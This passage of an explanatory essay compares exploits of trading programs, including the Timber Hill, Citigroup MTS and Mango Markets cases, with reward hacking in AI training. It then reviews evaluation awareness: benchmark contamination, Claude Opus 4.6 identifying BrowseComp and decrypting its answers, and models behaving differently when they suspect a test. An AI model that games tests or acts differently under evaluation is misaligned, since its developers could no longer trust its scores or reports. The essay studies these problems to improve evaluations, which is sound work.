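| Buy 1,000 | 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buy 10 | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
| Buy 10 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buy 10 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Buy 10 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sell 1,040 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |

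The purchases cost 104,570 kroner and the sale brings in 106,080, for a profit of 1,510. Without the small purchases, the trader would have sold the 1,000 shares at 100.00 and lost 500. Each small purchase adds 500 kroner to the resale value of the first block, and the trader gets back nearly all of the about 1,000 kroner it costs.

A trader profits most from a single large sale. The real traders sold the quantity that the program offered to buy, then sold any remaining shares at falling prices. In the example, selling two blocks of 520 shares would reduce the profit to 1,250 kroner.

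The exploit depends on the program counting trades instead of shares. If the quotes moved in proportion to size, by 0.50 for every 1,000 shares, the four small purchases would raise them by only 0.02 in total, and the trader would lose about 520 kroner. Under Hanson's rule, which has no spread, the same round trip would break even.

The sequence worked only in shares with few other buyers and sellers, and the traders had to finish it before somebody else interrupted, often within a few minutes. They sometimes lost money. Their gross profits were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,500 kroner per case. The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging widely.

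### Whether it was manipulation

A district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010, giving them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscating 270,000 kroner. An appeals court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

Although the vote was split, all five judges found that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced an artificial price. It did not matter that the price was artificial for only a few minutes. The judges relied on a 2011 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union about a trader who had held a share price down for one second, bought 4,350 shares in that time, and could sell them within minutes at a gain of nearly 10%.

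The judges of Norway's Supreme Court divided over whether to apply an unwritten exception in criminal law for conduct that a statute covers by its wording but was not meant to punish. Writing for the majority, Judge Webster applied the exception, though with some doubt. She gave weight to expert testimony that people in the market generally accepted such trading. The trades were genuine and open, and the men were small investors who had done little harm to the wider market. The men had also removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way.

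Webster also considered that a company that trades by computer may decide that fixing a flaw would cost more than leaving it, and accept that others will profit from it. She was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a program its owner had chosen to run.

Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, answered most of these points. The traders had revealed a weakness, but they had also exploited it for months, and they could have reported it to the regulator. They moved the price only to profit from the movement. He also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader. A person who traded like this program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not correct itself, so the artificial prices kept returning. A bank's head of derivatives had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares affected the bank's own products.

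*Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation to securities firms, quotes a further concern the district court had raised. If such trading were legal, more people would do it, and the resulting swings could drive investors away. The prosecution argued that the men had misled the market, not just Timber Hill.

The two sides were partly answering different questions, since the majority's point about the repaired program concerns the effect of the trading after somebody noticed it, while the minority's concerns the months before. The point about small sums is weaker as a general argument because the flaw did not limit how many people could use it. One of the traders made a similar point in his own defense, saying that "any rational investor" could have done the same, according to a *Financial Times* report in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

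### Dealers who had to keep quoting

Timber Hill's weakness was a mistake in its own program, whereas the predictable behaviour on the bond-trading platform MTS came from the market's rules. MTS required its dealers to quote firm buying and selling prices for certain government bonds for a minimum time each day. This ensured there was always somebody to trade with, and it also put a large quantity of binding offers on display.

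The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005), a decision by the UK regulator, describes how the bank Citigroup used those offers. In July 2004 one of its traders noticed that the displayed quantities had grown and the spreads had narrowed. For a plan they called "Dr Evil", colleagues then adapted their software to accept many offers almost simultaneously, instead of entering orders one by one as they normally had to.

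Speed mattered because each dealer set its quotes as if it might have to absorb a single sale, not as if the seller might be selling to every dealer at once. Suppose 20 dealers each offer to buy €10 million of a bond at a price of 100. If someone sells to them one after another and all the dealers lower their quotes by 0.01 after each sale, the average price is 99.905. If the seller reaches all 20 before any of them can react, every sale goes through at 100, and the seller receives €190,000 more.

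On the morning of 2 August 2004, Citigroup's traders bought 66,214 futures contracts on European government bonds. Bond prices are closely linked to futures prices, and both rose. Shortly before 10:30, their software sent 188 sell orders to the MTS trading platform in 18 seconds, covering 119 different bonds. Citigroup sold about €11.3 billion of bonds there, roughly an average day's trading, and another €1.5 billion on other platforms.

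The traders had intended to sell only €8 to €9 billion. They had assumed that 20–30% of the orders would fail, but none did. Confirmations were also slow to arrive, so they thought the software had not worked and activated it again for some of the bonds. An hour later they bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The day's profit was $18.2 million.

The dealers withdrew in response. The total on offer for the 119 bonds fell from about €12.4 billion at 10:25 to €195 million at 10:35. One French government bond went from 22 dealers to none, and 20 minutes later only three had returned. Quotes for the most heavily traded bonds recovered within two and a half hours, but some dealers stayed away for up to three days. Two days after the sale, MTS temporarily limited how much could be traded in any two minutes.

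The regulator found that Citigroup had failed to act with due care and to supervise its traders. It made the bank give up the profit and pay a further £4 million penalty. It did not accuse Citigroup of manipulation, and it concluded that the bank had not set out to disrupt the platform and that the strategy had not depended on distorting prices.

Some of the evidence in the notice seems to count against that last conclusion. An email outlining the original idea included a proposal to "drive up" the futures price before selling the bonds, and listed the departure of smaller dealers from the market as a possible benefit. But the person who wrote it was not one of the traders who carried out the plan, and some of those traders had not seen it. Citigroup's purchases made up about 18% of the futures trading that morning, so they may have contributed to the rise in prices without being its main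 cause.

Critics objected to a fine without a finding of manipulation. The finance professor Jayanth Varma called the order misguided and wrote that the trades had exposed serious flaws in the market (*FSA order on Citigroup misguided*, 2005). The platform's own appeals board, however, found that Citigroup had broken rules on professional conduct and on the smooth operation of the market, and suspended the bank from MTS's Italian company for a month, according to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005).

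### The legal position

No general rule allows traders to exploit a program just because it is predictable. The Norwegian acquittal rested on the circumstances of that case. A month after the judgment, the prosecutor gave a talk on whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party is a robot. His slides, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), emphasize that all five judges found the market had been manipulated, that the majority had been in doubt, and that each new case would need its own assessment. They also raise the possibility of making traders give up their profits without a criminal conviction.

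European rules have since become more explicit about trading by computer. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet applies in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, covers orders placed by any method, including algorithmic trading. Such orders count as manipulation if they have certain effects on the market, such as disrupting the trading system or making genuine orders harder to identify. These effects fit a large number of orders better than a few small purchases by hand.

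The best-known recent case in the United States involves Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that automatically lent users money against the value of their positions. In October 2022, Eisenberg opened two accounts on the platform and placed opposite bets on the price of its token. He bought large amounts of the token on three other exchanges, which raised its price and therefore the value of one bet, and borrowed against that bet. Then he sold the tokens, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other bet. In total he took out more than $100 million, nearly everything the platform held.

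The lending rule was a safeguard against bad loans. It valued collateral at the current market price, as designed, but a borrower could change that price for long enough to get a loan.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but in May 2025 the trial judge overturned the verdict for two reasons, which the law firm WilmerHale describes in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*. The judge threw out the commodities fraud and manipulation convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York, where they had brought the case. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement. The platform had no rules against manipulation and did not require borrowers to repay, so in his view Eisenberg had told it nothing untrue.

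The decision gives limited support to the idea that "code is law", meaning that anything a program permits is allowed, although supporters of the idea welcomed the ruling. The judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the token's price, and prosecutors might have been able to charge him elsewhere. The absence of platform rules helped him only with the fraud charge and did not excuse his manipulation of prices on the other exchanges.

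Prosecutors appealed. In a December 2025 brief, they argued that the platform's user guide did require borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral, and that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They also compared the lending program to the software banks use to approve loans, since people controlled both, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They wrote that the people who ran Mango Markets could change or pause the program, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

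### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Timber Hill is the case most like training a model, because a single optimizer faced a fixed rule and did not need anyone else to make a mistake. But the two traders had worked out the rule and used it deliberately, as had Citigroup's traders and Eisenberg, so courts could ask what they intended and whether they had lied. Those questions have no clear counterpart when training reinforces a behaviour by blind selection, because the model may not represent the safeguard at all.

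Market makers can also defend themselves. Timber Hill rewrote its program, and the dealers on MTS stopped quoting within minutes, although they were obliged to quote for part of the day. By contrast, a verifier or penalty in a training run normally applies the same rule to every answer until a developer intervenes.

A developer also gets less warning than the owner of a market maker. An exploited market maker loses money, and its owner can find the loss in the accounts, although Timber Hill's program kept trading the same way for months. In training, exploitation and real improvement both raise the score.

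## Standard features that let a model recognize a test

Because exploitation and real improvement both raise the training score, developers also check finished models on separate tests, or *benchmarks*. Designers give every model the same questions in the same format so that results can be compared, and they mark the questions so that developers can keep them out of training data. Both practices also make a test easier to recognize. A model that recognizes a test can look up the answers or behave differently than it does with ordinary users.

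### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a test's designer puts in every document belonging to the test. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, has a long random identifier in each task. Before training a model, a developer can search the data for this string and drop every document that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that the string also allows a check after training. A model that can reproduce the string has very probably trained on a document that contained it, since this kind of identifier has more than 10³⁶ possible values, too many for a model to realistically guess.

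Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench canary string in their own canary strings, so that developers who had never heard of these benchmarks would still filter them out. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the BIG-bench string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation.

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the system works only if developers know about the strings and choose to act on them. A developer who wants to train on the test can ignore the strings, and could even use them to find the questions.

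### What a reproduced string proves

At least five well-known models have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. There is separate evidence that GPT-4 was trained on the test. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's report that BIG-bench examples had leaked into the training data.

For the other models, knowing the string shows only that some document containing it got into the training data, and that document may have been a blog post with no test questions in it. Google, for instance, filters by the text of the questions rather than by canary string, so a post that only quotes the string would pass. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* takes the model's knowledge of the string as a sign that Google filters too weakly. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds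 that text matching misses benchmarks that nobody at Google thought to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that matching the questions is the stronger method, because it also catches copies with the string removed. The commenter would have preferred to use both methods, which seems right, since they miss different documents.

Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic says it did filter by canary string. It also used two other filters. One removed documents with at least five exact matches to a test's questions and answers. The other removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. Some test material still got through, partly because its formatting differed. The canary string may have got through the same way, but nobody outside the company can check.

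Such a leak can inflate a score, as one of Claude's answers shows. A question from the AIME mathematics competition asked for a probability as a fraction *m*/*n* and for the sum *m* + *n*. Claude calculated 27,903/32,768, which would give a sum of 60,671, but then wrote 237, the correct answer. Because its calculation was wrong, it had almost certainly memorized the answer. Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that text-matching filters miss reworded test questions, which also remain widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, another developer's open model.

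A model may have been trained on a string even if it can't reproduce it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in examples used to train models to rewrite emails. To measure memorization, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each and calculated the true code's *exposure*. Exposure is log₂ 10,000 minus the base-2 logarithm of the true code's rank, so it is 13.3 if the code ranks first and 6.6 if it ranks hundredth.

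Whether the models remembered a code depended heavily on how it appeared in training. When the email contained the code, the models learned to copy it, and even after many repetitions they often couldn't recall it when shown the same email without it. When the researchers blanked the code out of the email but kept it in the required answer, the models had to memorize it, and a few repetitions could be enough. The models could also remember codes seen late in training better than codes seen more often but earlier.

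A code's exposure also depended on the other planted codes. Codes that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure if the training data also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but not if every code appeared twice. These experiments covered fine-tuning, a late and comparatively short stage of training, so the numbers don't carry over to the web-scale data where the BIG-bench string would appear. Still, the results make it hard to infer from a failed recall that a developer's filter worked.

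### A model that found the answers to its own test

OpenAI's benchmark BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The answers are published in scrambled form, so an ordinary search should not turn them up. In a correction dated 6 March 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a better detection method found 11 answers obtained in unintended ways in runs where one copy of the model coordinated several others. The method found three more in runs with a single agent.

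In two of the 11 cases, Claude went beyond finding leaked material, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, The Decoder's news report on Anthropic's account. In one, Claude had processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages without finding the answer. The question was so oddly specific that Claude began to suspect it came from a test. It went through the benchmarks it knew of, identified the right one, and recovered the protected answers. It then submitted the answer directly in one case and first confirmed it with an ordinary search in the other.

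Claude tried the same strategy on 16 further questions and failed because of technical obstacles. On four questions, Claude completely abandoned the original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. All 18 attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6, so they show a repeatable tendency in that model but not necessarily in others.

| | Multi-agent | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by the new method | 11 | 3 |
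| Share of the 1,266 questions | 0.87% | 0.24% |
| Score before correction | 86.81% | 83.97% |
| Score after correction | 86.57% | 83.73% |

The rates cover all the flagged answers, not just the two in which Claude identified the test. The gap between the rates is also limited evidence of a real difference, because the single-agent figure counts only answers that an earlier check had missed, and with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 6% of the time.

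The leaks had little effect on the score. When Anthropic blocked them and repeated the 11 multi-agent questions, Claude still got eight right. Anthropic simply marked the three single-agent answers wrong. Each correction removed three correct answers, or 0.24 points.

Critics objected to how Anthropic told the story. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* points out that the key was public and stored with the answers, so the scrambling could only keep the answers out of search results. Where a website restricted access, Claude usually failed. This is a fair objection to any claim that Claude broke a strong protection, but it does not affect the finding that Claude worked out from the style of a question that it was taking a test, and then worked out which test it was.

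Anthropic does not regard the incident as an alignment failure, because nobody had told Claude to limit its search. On that view, the test is at fault because its protection assumed that nobody would look for the answers. Designers can prevent this by removing access to the open web. BrowseComp-Plus, a later variant, lets models search only a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every model also searches the same material. However, it no longer tests how well a model handles the real web.

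### Knowledge of how tests are designed

Recognizing a test can affect a model's score even if the model hasn't found the answers. Safety tests measure how a model behaves, and the model may behave better if it believes somebody is checking.

Anthropic found evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 still associated a distinctive prompt format with the published experiment that used it. In that experiment, a fictional company called Jones Foods wanted the model to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes cited the company's instructions when a prompt used the format without mentioning them. The final version rarely did. But when researchers used a second model to put Claude's internal activity into words, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the experiment was published. This evidence is only suggestive, because the second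 model was made from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and may have supplied the association itself.

In the same round of testing, Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for misalignment, saw no serious misbehaviour in two early versions of the model. But the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that its results were little evidence either way and gave no formal assessment.

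A model could also learn what tests look like in general, without having seen any particular one. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, studied this by writing artificial documents about seven traits of evaluations:

- answers in a form that a program can check
- conflicting goals
- ethical dilemmas
- harmful requests
- inconsistent environments
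- placeholders, such as an invented company name
- unusual access to systems or information

They trained three models on about 106 million tokens of these documents and ran five safety benchmarks before and after. The models were Nemotron (49 billion parameters), Qwen3 (32 billion) and GLM 4.7 Flash (30 billion). Every row of the table except the last gives the percentage of requests the model refused.

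| Benchmark | Nemotron | Qwen3 | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 9.7 → 30.7 | 8.0 → 22.7 | 50.0 → 43.4 |
| StrongREJECT | 38.3 → 55.9 | 24.0 → 33.9 | 95.5 → 85.8 |
| Triggers, hypothetical version | 47.0 → 55.5 | 31.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 63.0 |
| Triggers, real version | 68.0 → 68.5 | 45.0 → 60.0 | 71.5 → 76.5 |
| OR-Bench, harmful requests | 72.0 → 80.0 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 84.0 → 88.0 |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests | 4.5 → 12.2 | 8.8 → 8.2 | 26.1 → 23.0 |
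| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 39.7 → 2.8 | 37.0 → 8.8 | 18.7 → 8.3 |

Nemotron and Qwen3 became much safer by these measures. GLM refused fewer requests on two of the benchmarks, but the answers it gave there became less harmful.

### Recognition or a general change

Deckenbach and colleagues conclude that the models learned to respond to the structure of a test. Documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas may instead have made the models more careful everywhere, in which case the higher scores would reflect a real improvement.

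The Triggers results partly test whether the models were reacting to signs of an evaluation. If they were, the shift should be larger in the hypothetical version than in the real one. Nemotron's shift was larger, at 8.5 points against 0.5. Qwen3 gained 15 points in both versions, and GLM gained only in the real one. But a model might also recognize the real version as part of a benchmark, so equal gains don't rule out recognition.

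The harmless requests in OR-Bench measure general caution. Nemotron's refusals of them nearly tripled, so part of its shift is probably a greater readiness to refuse in general. Qwen3 refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before, so general caution can't explain its gains. It could have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or better at recognizing which answers score well on a test.

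The control runs rule out the possibility that any further training would have had this effect on Qwen3. After training on random web pages, it refused less than before on every benchmark. The evidence from GLM is weaker, because training on random web pages cut its harmful actions to 8.0%, about as far as training on the documents about evaluations did.

Deckenbach and colleagues also looked only at answers in which the model never mentioned being tested. Nemotron was still safer on five of six measures and Qwen3 on four, and refusals were about 9 points higher on average. They take this as a sign that the knowledge affects behaviour even when the model doesn't mention a test, but a general change in behaviour would produce the same result.

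The study therefore shows that reading about evaluations can raise safety scores, but not that the models behave worse when nobody is testing them. Showing that would require comparing the same models on real users' requests. A further control model, trained on documents that discuss harmful requests and dilemmas but never mention tests, would also help.

Recognizing a test can also lower a model's safety score. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, researchers gave Gemini three sets of invented situations, including one in which an AI system could avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. A judging model read Gemini's reasoning for signs that it thought the situation was fake. Gemini's overall rate of unethical actions was hardly lower in runs with such signs.

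Gemini behaved better when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that Gemini's beliefs about the test caused its behaviour. Still, a developer can't assume that a test which looks artificial gives either an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in ordinary use.

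### Tests that developers cannot predict

The usual remedy is to keep tests private or choose the questions at random. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, works out when these measures give developers better incentives. It focuses on developers, who may train a model narrowly on the tasks a benchmark covers even if no question has leaked.

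In the paper's setup, an evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks. A developer then trains a model to get the highest expected score. Society cares about the model's average performance over all tasks, weighted by importance, but the evaluator knows only some of the tasks.

Suppose there are ten equally important skills, a published test covers three of them, and a model's skill levels can be any numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. The developer gets the highest test score by setting the three tested skills to 0.58 and the other seven to 0. The model scores 0.58 on the test but averages only 0.17 over all ten skills. Setting all ten skills to 0.32 would nearly double the average but lower the test score to 0.32.

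Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves some tasks out. If the evaluator instead draws one task secretly and at random from those it knows, the developer should train for whatever it thinks might come up. A developer who thinks all ten skills are equally likely to be tested would choose the equal levels. As with the planted trigger word that earned a reward only half the time, narrow training is no longer reliably rewarded.

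The loss to society is then at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, μ gives the importance of each task, and π̃ is the developer's belief about which tasks may come up. TV is the total variation distance between μ and π̃, or how much probability would have to move. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4. Since no loss can exceed *B*, the bound says nothing once the distance reaches 0.25.

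This result depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. The evaluator in the example still can't test the other seven skills, and a developer who guessed that the evaluator knew just three would train only for those three, despite the random draw.

Repeated testing gives the developer the information it needs to make that guess. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each round, the bound on the loss after *t* rounds is

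$$4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt + N},$$

where *N* is the number of tasks in the world. This assumes that the developer knows all the tasks and starts with correct beliefs about their importance. With 400 tasks, the bound becomes useless after 34 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks each time, and after five rounds if it reveals 32.

Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can recover most of the benefit by finding the skills it has neglected and adding them to its tests, for instance after users report failures. The evaluator has to do this faster than developers learn what it tests. They note that many benchmarks are in the worst position because they publish all their tasks and seldom update them. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

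The theory has support from a simulation, but not yet from real developers. Truong and colleagues derived eight skills from the results of 48 AI test takers on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, and assumed that the evaluator knew only four of them. The simulated developers behaved as the theorems predict, but nobody trained a language model under the two kinds of test.

### The cost in comparability

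A test with few tasks reveals little, but its results are noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 36 randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. If two models face separate draws, the standard error of the difference between them is about 7 points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be luck.

Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which weights noise and the loss from narrow training equally. With 400 tasks, a standard deviation of 30 points and an evaluator that replaces a tenth of its selection each round, the formula gives about two tasks, for a standard error of 21 points. Few customers could choose between models on such noisy results, though the noise might be acceptable in the theory, where developers care only about their expected score.

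A test can also keep its questions private without randomizing them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs models itself on its own hidden puzzles, and every model gets the same ones, so the scores are comparable. In early 2026 it reported 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors, so they have to trust the foundation. The puzzle format is also public, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on the published puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, though not specifically for ARC-AGI-2.

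A model can notice a test while taking it, even if the questions are secret or randomly selected. Claude became suspicious of BrowseComp because of how a question was written, and a secret question in the same style could have made it suspicious too. Secrecy would only have kept Claude from finding the answer. Deckenbach and colleagues therefore recommend making tests resemble ordinary use and keeping both the questions and descriptions of the testing methods out of training data. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with public scrutiny, because other researchers need those descriptions to judge whether a test is any good.
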